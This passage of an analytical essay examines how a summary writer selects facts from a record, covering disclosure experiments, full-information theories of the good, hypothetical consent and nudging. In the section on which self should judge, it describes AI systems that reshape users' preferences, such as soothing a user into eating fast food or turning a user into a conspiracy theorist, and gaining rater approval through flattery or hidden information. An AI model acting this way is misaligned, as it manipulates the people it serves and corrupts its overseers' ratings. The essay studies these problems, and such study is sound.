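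In experiments, disclosure usually stops before senders have revealed everything. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which one player could disclose private information to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average and adjusted how much they withheld to match.

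Seeing part of the information doesn't seem to make people more suspicious of the rest. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information. They expected that disclosing only one would make receivers more suspicious of the other, but it did not.

These experiments are mostly about missing facts. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested how people interpret facts that someone has picked from a larger pool. In the experiment, 414 students played a game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. The letter A was on 45 per cent of the balls in a red urn and 10 per cent of those in a yellow urn. The sender knew the colour, saw some balls drawn from the urn and could show the receiver one or three of them. The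 receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accuracy, while senders earned more the higher the receiver's estimate.

When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, receivers gave an average probability of 0.82, which is correct. When he had 50 balls and could show one, he would almost certainly have an A to show whatever the colour. An A from a sender who always shows his best ball is therefore almost no evidence, and the answer should be about 0.50. Receivers gave an average of 0.64, while a wholly naive receiver would still say 0.82.

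Some senders avoided showing their best balls, which made an A slightly more informative than that. When senders could show three balls out of 50, Farina and colleagues classed 17 per cent as averse to deception because they did this when the urn was yellow. But even allowing for how senders behaved, receivers who saw one ball out of 50 gave answers about 10 percentage points too high on average. A mixture of naive and sophisticated receivers fits the results. Cao and Sun assume a wholly naive reader in their own model, but they also interpret such experiments as evidence that people are somewhat sceptical, though not enough.

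Letting the sender show more balls helped only when the pool was small. With ten balls available, showing three instead of one raised the correlation between the receiver's answer and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, the correlation did not improve.

Readers of ordinary summaries are probably less sceptical than these students, who knew how many balls the sender had and learned the truth after each of 30 rounds. Few readers know how long the full record is, and many never find out what it contains. The senders also had a reason to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show what people infer when the writer shares their interests, as in Guo and Spiess's model.

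A reader can also misread a selection by counting a fact she already knew as new evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model someone who treats an AI system's advice as independent of what she already knows, and find that informative advice can then make her decision worse. If the payment reviewer had already heard about the double charges and counted the summary's mention of them as new evidence, her estimate of the chance of a fault would rise from 40 to 80 per cent.

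### Which reader should the writer assume?

The case for assuming a sophisticated reader is strongest when the same people read the same kind of summary every day and later find out what happened. They can learn the rule for choosing facts and then infer more from a short page than it states. Assuming this also means treating them as people who can think about where their information comes from. The flight controllers who used Vista were close to this situation.

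For most other readers, it is safer to assume naivety. If the writer shares the reader's aims, a sophisticated reader who understands the rule can always do at least as well as a naive one, because she can also take the page at face value. A rule that keeps the naive reader's loss low therefore protects both, but a rule designed for sophisticated readers may leave naive readers with a large loss. In the example with minor faults and double charges, the code is worse on average than always showing the double charges if more than one reader in 41 is naive. The experiments suggest that the real share of naive readers is far higher.

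Assuming that readers are sophisticated also gives a self-interested writer an easy excuse. If he reports the heavy-load result only when it is good, he could say that his page misleads nobody who thinks about it, because a reviewer who knows his rule will hold the update when the result is missing. But a naive reviewer will approve it, and the writer has good reason to expect that many reviewers are naive.

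A standard of legitimacy should therefore assume a naive reader unless the writer has evidence that the actual readers know the rule for choosing the facts. But the standard can't depend only on how accurate the naive reader's estimates are. The housing algorithm improved her estimates of value by choosing characteristics that pushed her towards an answer it had already computed. She would still be wrong about why the home was worth that much.

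Writers can often avoid choosing between the two readers by stating what a sophisticated reader would infer. After a list of failed checks, "all other checks passed" takes one line and reduces the naive reader's loss to zero. "No faults of either kind" does the same for the update with neither fault. The writer who reports heavy-load results only when they are good could state that rule above the pass count. Even a reviewer who had never thought to ask would then know to hold the update.

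## What would it mean for a fully informed reader to endorse the selection?

A reviewer who learns the writer's rule can accept it or object to it. To apply the third standard, hypothetical endorsement, the writer has to work out what the reviewer would say if she also knew everything in the record. The idea comes from a family of theories about what is good for a person, and philosophers' objections to those theories help show how the test could go wrong.

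### From a person's good to a page of facts

People often want things that are bad for them because they don't know enough. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty person who wants to drink from a glass but wouldn't if she knew it held poison. Full-information theories therefore define a person's good by what she would want if she knew the facts. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two options is the one preferred by people fully acquainted with both. Richard Brandt developed it in detail in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. On his account, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

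The simplest version of this standard selects the facts that a fully informed reader would want to see for herself. It fails because a reader who already knows the full record has no use for a summary of it. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author illustrate the same flaw with someone who wants to see a film. She would do well to look up the session times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and has no wish to look.

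Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by turning the informed person into an adviser. He imagines a person, A, and an improved version, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A and his circumstances and reasons faultlessly about how to achieve his ends. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, supposing that A+ were about to find himself in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear liquids would help. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, and his advice takes that into account.

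To judge a summary, the informed reader asks which facts she would want her actual self to see. The informed reviewer has read all 2,000 test results, but she is choosing a page for someone who has a few minutes and starts out thinking that 10 per cent of updates are faulty. She has to take those limits as given. If her actual self is a trainee, she would want the page to explain what a failed heavy-load test means, even though she no longer needs the explanation.

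Railton also describes the doubt that makes people want this sort of advice. Someone who wants a thing may suspect she has been "captivated by a few salient features" of it. A reviewer who has just read about 1,988 passes has good reason to wonder whether the same has happened to her.

### What the test has to specify

To ask whether a fully informed reader would endorse a selection, we have to specify what she knows and what she is judging. She has to know the omitted facts, or she is no better placed than her actual self. She may also need to know how the writer chose them. Two writers with different rules can produce the same page, and a reader who knows only the facts has to judge the two writers alike. Knowing the writer's aims also helps her when the rules don't settle a case. If the team that writes the summary is also held responsible for failed releases, she can expect it to mention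 a problem that the rules don't cover.

A fully informed reader could endorse the decision, the page or the rule. She may endorse one but not another, as in the case of the security officer who wants the update held and shows only the double charges. As before, the table assumes that each line takes reading time worth 0.5 and that the actual reviewer takes the page at face value.

| What the informed reviewer judges | Verdict | Reason |
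|---|---|---|
| The decision to hold | Endorses | Holding is worth 0 and approving −2 |
| The page, if this is her only decision | Endorses | It gains 1.5, and a page with both facts gains 1 |
| The page, if she can also order a rewrite | Rejects | It gains 0.9, and a page with both facts gains 1 |
| The officer's rule, if every record has only these two facts | Endorses | It always leads to the right decision |
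| The officer's rule, if every record has a third fact | Rejects | It sometimes makes her hold a good update |

The officer's rule is to show whatever favours holding. The officer can choose only between a pass count and a heavy-load result, and holding is right whenever either is bad. A reviewer who sees one line from the officer therefore decides as well as one who has read both.

Suppose there is also a second load test, just as reliable as the first, whose result depends only on whether the update is faulty. If one load test fails but the other and the pass count are good, the chance of a fault is about 12 per cent, and approving is worth about 3.8. The officer shows her only the failure, so she puts the chance of a fault at 40 per cent and holds the update. The longer the record, the more often he can find an alarming fact that the rest of the record outweighs.

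Endorsement can also be stronger or weaker. In the strong version, no other page within the attention limit would have been better. A page with both facts fails this test when approval is the only decision, because the second line takes time to read and doesn't affect the decision, though few reviewers would complain about one extra line. In the weaker version, the reader has no serious objection to the page. The writer could define this to mean that the page is worse than the best one by at most some small amount.

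The shortfall has to be measured against the best page. If it were measured against having no page, the writer-optimal reports on releases would pass, because their reader is right 70 per cent of the time with or without them. Even the strong version may leave the writer with several acceptable pages. Railton allows that A+ may find several options equally good for A, and pages that lead to the same action in the same reading time will tie.

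### How endorsement connects the other two standards

Suppose that becoming informed changes only the reader's beliefs, and that she cares about nothing except the decision and the time she spends reading. The writer can then calculate what she would endorse. As before, let *V*(*S*) be the expected payoff, judged on the full record, of the action she takes after seeing the facts in *S*. Let *c*(*S*) be the loss from the time it takes to read them. The informed reader ranks pages by

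*V*(*S*) − *c*(*S*).

The value of revealing all the facts in *S*, starting from an empty page and counting reading time, is

*V*(*S*) − *V*(∅) − *c*(*S*),

where ∅ is the empty page. Since *V*(∅) is the same whichever page the writer chooses, the two formulas put the pages in the same order. For this reader, endorsing a page as the best one amounts to saying that it has the highest value of revealing.

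Her endorsement therefore adds nothing to decision relevance unless she also cares about something else, such as having accurate beliefs or not being frightened into a decision. Railton takes a similar view of his own theory. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, and those facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them.

This also helps answer the philosopher David Enoch's challenge to full-information theories, which Sobel sets out. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if a person's desires are what make things good for her, Enoch asked, what could better-informed desires get right? Sobel answers that information gives her a more accurate idea of what each option would be like. The challenge is easier to answer for a summary, because the update is faulty or sound whatever the reviewer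 thinks of it.

Now suppose someone asks for her endorsement before the engineers have run the tests. She knows the writer's rule and aims but not the results. If record *r* comes up with probability *p*(*r*), and the rule σ then produces the page σ(*r*), she values the rule at

Σ *p*(*r*) × [*V*ᵣ(σ(*r*)) − *c*(σ(*r*))],

where the sum covers every possible record and *V*ᵣ is the payoff judged on record *r*. The rule she would endorse as the best is the one with the highest total. That is the reader-optimal rule, with her reading time included in her payoff.

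For a naive reader, judging pages and judging rules give the same result. Her response to a page depends only on what is on it, so changing the page for one record leaves every other term in the sum the same. The reader-optimal rule therefore maximizes each term separately, by showing for each record the page with the highest value of revealing.

This assumes that the writer can treat every record differently, but many writers have to follow a template. In the earlier example of the broken test, always reporting a failed test gained the reader 0.20 on average but lost her 0.30 whenever the test was broken. If she could choose only between reporting every failure and reporting none, she would endorse the first rule in advance but still object to the page it produced for a broken test. If the writer could report only the genuine failures, the reader would gain 0.35 on average and have no such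 objection.

With a sophisticated reader, the selection on every page can meet the endorsement standard even if the rule that produced it does not. Suppose an update is sound only if it has passed both a load test and a rehearsal of withdrawing it. It is equally likely to pass or fail each one, independently of the other, and the page has room for one result. Approving a sound update gains 10, and approving any other loses 40. One rule is always to show the load test result. Another is to show a failure if there is one, and otherwise the load test result.

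| Load test | Rehearsal | Always show the load test | Payoff | Show a failure if there is one | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | Load test passed | 0 | Load test passed | 10 |
| Passed | Failed | Load test passed | 0 | Rehearsal failed | 0 |
| Failed | Passed | Load test failed | 0 | Load test failed | 0 |
| Failed | Failed | Load test failed | 0 | Load test failed | 0 |

Under the first rule, "load test passed" leaves a 50 per cent chance that the rehearsal failed, so the reader holds. An informed reader can't fault the page on any record. When both passed, for example, "rehearsal passed" would have been no better, because if she took that unexpected line at face value she would again have held. She would still reject the rule, because under the second rule she can infer from the same line that both results were good, and she gains an average of 2.5 per update. A naive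 reader would gain nothing from the change, since she would still read the line as being about the load test alone.

The best rule, however, always passes the page-by-page test if the reader draws the right conclusions from it. Suppose a different page would have done better on one record, with the reader interpreting every page as before. Switching to that page for that record would raise the average, so the original rule could not have been the best. A writer who checks each page against what an informed reader would have wanted may therefore keep a poor rule, but will never have to reject the best one.

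### Can anyone be fully informed?

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind full-information theories as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in all the lives a person might lead, and argues that no one could occupy it. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, explains why, using the example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To fully appreciate either life, a person must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

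Sobel had made a related argument in 1994. As crazy88 and the co-author explain it, he considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process could drive the adviser mad.

Being fully informed about a test record is far less demanding. Given enough time, the reviewer could read all 2,000 results, and reading about the double charges wouldn't stop her from understanding the pass count. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only where "full information" means everything there is to know, and that Rosati might accept a theory that required only as much as the person is capable of knowing. According to Murphy (1999), Brandt's theory already required less information than Railton's, since it was limited to established facts.

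The objection has more force when the decision depends on what an experience is like. A patient choosing an operation can read every survival figure without knowing how it feels to live with the after-effects. If Sobel is right that some lives can be judged only by living them, no amount of reading would make her fully informed, even if her record included other patients' accounts.

The order in which someone becomes informed is a more serious problem for summaries than it was in the original debate. If an informed reader's verdict depended on which fact she had read first, it could hardly settle which fact the writer should put first. Velleman (1988) and Loeb both argue that what a person wants can depend on how the information is presented to her. Railton suggests that one could work out what A+ wants by changing A's beliefs a few at a time, but admits that this works only if the order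 of the changes makes no difference.

The problem disappears for a reader who updates her beliefs correctly. The reviewer ends up at 24 per cent whether she reads the pass count or the double charges first. Real people may be less consistent. A company could try the test by giving some reviewers the full record and asking which page they would have wanted, but it should vary the order in which they read it. Sobel describes the same precaution for finding out which ice cream someone likes best, since the taste of toothpaste might spoil whichever flavour came first.

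Railton also warns that giving people the information may change the attitudes one is trying to measure, which would be a problem for such a trial. A reviewer who knows about the double charges may find it hard to imagine how the page looks to someone who doesn't.

### An adviser who has become a stranger

Rosati's other objection is that a person may not care what her informed self wants. In Norlin's example, someone hates chocolate, and the fact that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would like a chocolate pie gives her no reason to order one. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that the informed self may have goals of its own. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that doesn't show what is good for the neighbour. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence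 means promoting the other person's good, which the theory was supposed to define.

Neither problem arises for the reviewer if only her beliefs change. A commenter on the LessWrong post proposes that an AI system giving advice should work this way, keeping the person's values and replacing her beliefs with more accurate ones. If someone wants water but is reaching for a glass of bleach, the system would advise her to have water instead. The informed reviewer keeps her actual payoffs and can judge every page by them, so nobody has to define what is good for her first.

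But facts can change what people care about as well as what they believe. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but would stop caring if he learned that it was a robot without consciousness. Suppose the payment record includes letters from customers whom an earlier update had charged twice, and reading them leads the reviewer to put the loss from a faulty update at 150 instead of 40. If the chance of a fault is 12 per cent, as in the example with two load tests, the value she places on approving falls from 3.8 to about −9.7. The informed reviewer would want her actual self to hold the update, and the officer's page would achieve that. Her actual self could fairly object that someone with different priorities had made the decision for her.

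Shemmer proposes a condition that rules this out. The informed self should give only advice that the actual self could in principle accept, because someone she has good reason to trust could see the justification for it. Nobody could justify to the reviewer a page that leaves her believing the chance of a fault is 40 per cent when it is 12 per cent. The letters are different because they changed the informed reviewer's mind, and the writer can put the most important one on the page.

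The actual reviewer would still decide what to make of it. Shemmer imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, which the information permits but does not require, and argues that the actual self would have no reason to follow. Similarly, a reviewer could read the letters and keep her figure at 40 without making a mistake. The writer should show her the letter and let her decide on the figure.

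Sobel also worried that an adviser who had experienced much better lives might decide that the actual person was better off dead. The closest parallel for a summary is an informed reader who has lost patience with her actual self and would rather tell her what to do than give her any facts. If only the decision and the reading time matter, and her actual self would obey, she would be right to give the order, because "Hold" is quicker to read than either test result.

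### When informed readers disagree

A person's outlook changes over the years, so her informed selves at different ages may give conflicting advice. Sobel called this the problem of too many voices. crazy88 and a co-author suggest simulating many versions of the person and letting them vote and trade with one another, as in a parliament.

The reviewer's outlook is unlikely to change much while she decides about an update, but she may not know which decisions she will face. If approval is her only decision, the page with only the double charges is better by 0.5. If she can also order a rewrite, the page with both facts is better by 0.1. Both differences are in the same units, so no vote is needed. The writer should show both facts only if the chance that she will have the rewrite option is more than five in six.

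Choosing one page for two people who start with different beliefs is harder. Suppose a second reviewer has the same payoffs but thinks that only 5 per cent of such updates are faulty. After reading both facts, she would put the chance of a fault at 13 per cent, and approving would be worth about 3.5 to her. If she read only about the double charges, she would put the chance at 24 per cent and hold. The table shows how far each page falls short of the best one for each reviewer, as she would judge it if fully informed.

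| Facts shown | Shortfall for the reviewer who starts at 10% | Shortfall for the reviewer who starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0 |
| Pass count only | 2 | 0.5 |
| Double charges only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 |

Under the strong version of the test, no page satisfies both reviewers, because the first wants only the double charges and the second would rather approve without reading anything. But if each would accept a shortfall of up to 1, the page with both facts is the only one that neither would object to.

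## Does hypothetical endorsement make a selection legitimate?

A reader may approve of a selection only because she has read it. If she would have approved of the opposite selection just as readily, the writer can't use her approval to choose between them. The same problem arises in *Nudge* (2008), in which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend presenting choices in ways that steer people without removing any option. Their stated aim is to make people "better off, as judged by themselves", but this standard doesn't specify when people judge or what they have seen by then.

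### Approval that the selection produces

The economist Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argued that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of "as judged by themselves". Sometimes the phrase refers to what a person actually endorses, even while she gives in to temptation. More often it refers to what she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, which is close to hypothetical endorsement. Sugden thought this second meaning covered many more cases, but only by letting planners bring back their own view of what is good for people.

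Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied that the phrase works differently in three kinds of case:

- Some people already know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it. Luke means to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages.
- Some people have a problem with self-control and know it. Joan wants to drink less, and she cuts back after learning that four in five students at her university drink twice a month or less.
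- Some people would be content with either of two outcomes, depending on the nudge. Thomas is one of them.

Thomas has a serious illness and isn't sure whether to have an operation. He will follow his doctor's advice, for or against, if the doctor stresses how much he could lose by doing the opposite. Whether he has the operation or refuses it, he thinks he is better off.

His approval would therefore justify both doctors. Sunstein accepts that the criterion doesn't give a unique answer, but he thinks it rules some options out. Gretchen, for example, used to choose high-calorie meals and liked them, but she now chooses salad because her employer has moved it to the front of the cafeteria. She likes the salad too, but if she didn't, the new layout would fail the criterion. To choose between the options that remain, Sunstein would either study people's welfare directly or find out what informed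 people select when they choose actively.

Sugden replied that Thomas's approval is less stable than this assumes. The doctor has only brought out the preference that goes with his emphasis, rather than replacing one lasting preference with another. Shortly before surgery, Thomas might read a medical website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. His judgement depends on the frame (how someone presents the options), so it can't determine which frame the doctor should use.

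More information might not help Thomas. Even if he were fully informed and knew both the survival rate and the death rate, he might still be swayed by whichever one he was thinking about.

So the dispute is about whether Thomas has a preference that doesn't depend on how the options are framed. Sugden doubts that he does. Economists who rely on such preferences define them as what a person would choose without errors, but he objects that they offer no independent way to identify an error. In his reading, *Nudge* infers from the harm obesity does that obese Americans must be making a mistake in how they reason about food, without identifying a particular one. Removing the errors might not remove the frame's influence either, since a cafeteria's layout could also sway people who make no errors.

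Sunstein grants this last point, and his own example, Gretchen, has no bias but still responds to the layout. But he thinks that in many ordinary cases a nudge affects only people who are biased or uninformed. Researchers can test that claim for a particular page. If experienced reviewers make the same decision whichever fact comes first, and only trainees are swayed by the order, the experienced reviewers' decision is some evidence of what the trainees would want.

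Surveys can't easily settle what people want, because the questions themselves frame the choice. Sunstein asked about 200 people whether they had any self-control issue, and 70 per cent said yes. Sugden pointed out that the question opened with "Many people believe", which is a nudge of the kind that worked on Joan. He preferred evidence from what people do, such as their use of a British betting firm's panic button, which lets gamblers lock their own accounts. The firm had 2.7 million online users, who locked about 3,000 accounts a week with the button.

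### Endorsement that survives the opposite emphasis

A stricter test would count a reader's approval only if she still approved when shown the opposite emphasis. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) formalize this test for economics in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. They show that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling people's choices.

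Suppose 100 patients face the same choice as Thomas:

| Number of patients | If the doctor stresses the benefits | If the doctor stresses the risks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Operation | Operation |
| 25 | No operation | No operation |
| 35 | Operation | No operation |

If all 100 patients are content with whatever they chose, both doctors get the approval of all 100. Under the stricter test, each doctor gets the approval of only 65. That test shows that the emphasis doesn't harm those 65, but it doesn't establish whether the emphasis is legitimate for the other 35, the only patients the emphasis affects.

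The doctor still has to say something to those 35. Following Sunstein's suggestion, he could look at the patients who choose consistently, of whom 40 out of 65, or 62 per cent, have the operation. Stressing the benefits would then lead the other 35 to the more popular choice. But the consistent patients are a poor guide if the others waver because their cases differ, for example because they are older and surgery is riskier for them.

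A writer could also rely on general rules about what is prudent. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* defends this approach for public policy. A planner can't know whether displaying salad more prominently will benefit any particular customer, but it will do little harm and probably help many. Similarly, a writer could adopt the rule of putting unexplained failures above pass counts. Such a rule may well be sensible, but it is justified by the good results it usually leads to, so the reader's endorsement plays no part in justifying it.

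It would be better to give Thomas both emphases and tell him that people's choices often depend on which one they hear. This answer wouldn't pass the test, and one emphasis would still have to come first. But Thomas would learn that his decision is close and that he can't settle it with anyone else's figures.

The payment reviewer is in a better position. She approves the update if she sees only the pass count and holds it if she sees only the double charges, so neither action passes a test that includes both pages. But each page leaves out a fact relevant to whether the update is faulty. If the test covers only pages with both facts, and she updates her beliefs correctly, she holds the update regardless of which fact comes first. Whether the update is actually faulty gives an independent way to identify an error here. Sugden's objection matters most when the facts are settled and the reader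 has yet to decide how much she cares about each of them.

### Which self should judge?

A selection can also change what a reader cares about for years, so that they later judge the selection differently than they would have at the start. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in theory. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up eating fast food and feeling content. She then endorses what the assistant did, although it would have horrified her at the start.

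In their model, a person's current state of mind determines how she scores each thing the system does, and the system can change that state of mind. For example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so he scores the first one the system shows him at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him two conspiracy theories scores the same as doing nothing, and showing him three scores higher.

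Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose scores should count. Five of them are enough to show the difficulty:

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does to Bob | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Shows him conspiracies | Changing him can pay off |
| Bob at the end | Shows him conspiracies | It allows any change that he ends up approving |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one |
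| Bob as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | It can't help him to improve on that |
| Every Bob he might become | Leaves him alone | Doing nothing may be the only thing it allows |

Judging by Bob's view at the end resembles a common way of training language models. People read and rate a model's answers, and the training rewards the model for high ratings. Carroll and colleagues note that because people rate the answers after reading them, a model may learn to win approval through flattery or by hiding information. A rater who sees only a summary, not the record behind it, is in much the same position as Thomas after he listens to his doctor.

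The last rule in the table is the counterpart of the stricter test for Thomas. It allows the system to act only if every possible self would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system must choose one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that such a rule would probably have the system do nothing in most real situations, and concludes that a rule must also include some view about which changes in preference are good.

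A writer has the additional problem that she can't avoid choosing which facts to put first. In the earlier example of letters from customers whom an update had charged twice, a reviewer who sees only the test results approves the update under review. If the page opens with a letter, the reviewer estimates the loss from a faulty update at 150 instead of 40 and holds the update back.

| Page | Her payoff if a faulty update loses 40 | Her payoff if a faulty update loses 150 |
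|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 3.8 | −9.7 |
| Letter first | 0 | 0 |

Readers come to prefer whichever page they are given. The rule permits whichever page the writer starts from, because that page counts as "doing nothing". If the writer starts from the page of test results, the page with the letter fails because the reviewer with a loss of 40 does worse with it. The page of test results fails for the opposite reason if the writer starts from the page with the letter.

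A more promising approach is to judge the change by how it came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should adapt to some changes in a person's moral preferences and ignore others, and that telling them apart requires knowing what caused them. A system has more reason to adapt to a preference that someone reaches after thinking over all the information than to one she forms without doing so. Similarly, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system induced from serving a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision.

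By this measure, the letter is acceptable if it is typical of the customers' experiences and the reviewer can still look at the rest of the record and go back to her old figure. It would not be acceptable if the writer had picked the most distressing of 500 letters, even if the reviewer ended up equally sure that the loss was 150. Carroll and colleagues found that this distinction can't be drawn from the mathematics, since the influence on Bob can look desirable when the same numbers are paired with a different story.

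A system that writes summaries for the same person every day also faces a practical difficulty. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that current methods aim either at a permanently fixed set of preferences or at the preferences they infer from the user now. A summary that adapts to what a reader approves of today takes her current outlook as given, even if earlier summaries produced it.

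### Why does it matter what she would have said?

Even if the writer has avoided all these problems and an informed reader would endorse the page, it isn't obvious why that should matter, since she hasn't actually endorsed it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out two objections to relying on what people would have agreed to.

One objection is that hypothetical consent is no substitute for actual consent. Someone who uses your property with your permission has done nothing wrong, because you had the power to allow it and used that power. If you would have given permission but didn't, you never used that power. Enoch compares appealing to hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water in other circumstances.

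The other objection is that the reasons for consenting seem to do all the work. Enoch's main example is an unconscious patient who would have agreed to a blood transfusion that will save her life. Applied to a page of facts, his version of the argument runs as follows:

1. The page is legitimate because an informed reader would endorse it.
2. She would endorse it because of certain underlying reasons, such as that it helps her decide well in little time.
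3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the page is legitimate because of those underlying reasons.
5. So her endorsement does no work in making the page legitimate.

Enoch is prepared to accept everything up to step 4, but he denies that step 5 follows. He compares the argument with one about chemistry. Several different physical structures might make a substance soluble in water. If a biologist wants to explain what the substance does in a cell, and any of those structures would have had the same effect, the best explanation is that the substance is soluble, even though it is soluble because of its physical structure.

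In the same way, the patient might have agreed to the transfusion because she feared death, because she felt a duty to her family or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead in any of these cases, but may not if she would have refused, then the doctor needs to consider whether she would have agreed, but not why. Enoch supports this with a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions. The treatment might do her just as much good, but there is clearly an objection to giving it to her that doesn't apply to the first patient.

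The reply works better when hypothetical consent means what someone would agree to if she were conscious or well informed, because that leaves room for her own reasons, whatever they are. If it means what she would agree to if she were rational, the question may already amount to asking what she has reason to do, in which case the objection applies again.

Whether endorsement matters for a summary therefore depends on how much readers' reasons vary. For a reviewer who cares only about the decision and her reading time, endorsement adds nothing to the value of revealing, and step 5 is right. But another reviewer may want a fact because she will have to defend her decision to customers, and a third may dislike having facts withheld from her. The writer can't list all such reasons in advance, but she can account for ones she hasn't thought of by asking whether this reader would want the fact.

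Enoch answers the first objection by distinguishing two reasons people want their consent to count. They want their lives to fit their deep commitments, which he calls *non-alienation*, and they want the final say over certain matters, which he calls *sovereignty*. The Christian Scientist's case is mainly about non-alienation. Enoch illustrates sovereignty by imagining that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but how much salt to put on his dinner is still his decision.

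Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the wish for non-alienation, but not the wish for sovereignty. A doctor can respect an unconscious patient's commitments, for example. But if the decision is Enoch's and he has asked for the salt, what he would have chosen in other circumstances makes no difference. He adds that a dictatorship whose policies fitted everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship.

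A writer can respect what a reader cares about by producing a page she would endorse if she were informed. But if the choice of what went on the page was hers, her hypothetical endorsement doesn't give the writer permission to make it for her.

### Steering a reader to the right decision

Suppose a payment reviewer is too easily impressed by pass counts. When she reads both facts, she approves 60 per cent of the time, although approving is worth −2, so her expected payoff is −1.2. If the writer leaves out the pass count, she always holds and gets 0. If reading time is negligible and this is her only decision, her informed self would endorse the one-sided page.

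Enoch (2024), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, explains what is still wrong with a nudge that the person would endorse. Suppose a man keeps kosher but is sometimes tempted by bacon. A cafeteria owner who knows this moves the bacon away from eye level, and the man doesn't take it. He acted on his own commitments, and he had the final say, since he could still have reached for the bacon. But he didn't act on his commitments *because* he had the final say. Any explanation of why he passed up the bacon would have to mention the owner. Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the target through luck rather than skill.

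The reviewer with the one-sided page was in the same situation. She was free to approve, and holding was the decision she would want to make, but she made it partly because the writer had removed the fact that would have tempted her to approve.

One objection is that any useful fact would also help explain her decision. Enoch accepts that plainly telling the man which dish contains bacon would explain his choice, but sees nothing wrong with that, because the information explains the choice and the manner of giving it doesn't. Information also gives the man something to reason with, while a nudge arguably bypasses his reasoning. A one-sided summary does some of both, since the line about the double charges gives the reviewer a reason to hold, but leaving out the pass count influences her only by keeping a fact from her.

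Enoch's point about the missing connection is weaker in the case of the security officer who wanted to frighten an ordinary reviewer. That reviewer would have held even with both facts, so the omission explains why she overestimated the risk but not why she held. The reviewer's main complaint is about the false belief.

*Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* argues that a well-designed nudge doesn't bypass reasoning, because it gives reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. This is plausible for the order of facts. Readers reasonably take the top line as a sign of what matters most, so a writer who puts the most important fact there gives them accurate information. The argument is less plausible for an omission that the reader doesn't know about.

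A reader's good reasoning doesn't clear the writer of blame. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well under the influence of a nudge, but that its designer can then rely on them to guide themselves towards the designer's ends. The ordinary reviewer reasons correctly from the double charges to a 40 per cent chance of a fault, and the officer is counting on her to do so.

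The writer could instead show the easily impressed reviewer both facts and add that the chance of a fault is still 24 per cent, above the 20 per cent at which she should hold. If she then approves only 10 per cent of the time, her expected payoff is −0.2, so letting her decide on the evidence loses her only 0.2 compared with the one-sided page. If the difference were 20, the case for steering her would be stronger, but the writer would still have to justify doing it.

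Enoch holds that nudging always falls somewhat short of the ideal of autonomy, but that whether it wrongs anyone depends on what the two people owe each other. Nudging through a summary is hard to excuse on these terms. The reviewer relies on the writer to tell her what is in the record, and a writer who accepts that job, unlike an advertiser, has arguably agreed not to steer her by leaving things out.

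### A reader who could have been asked

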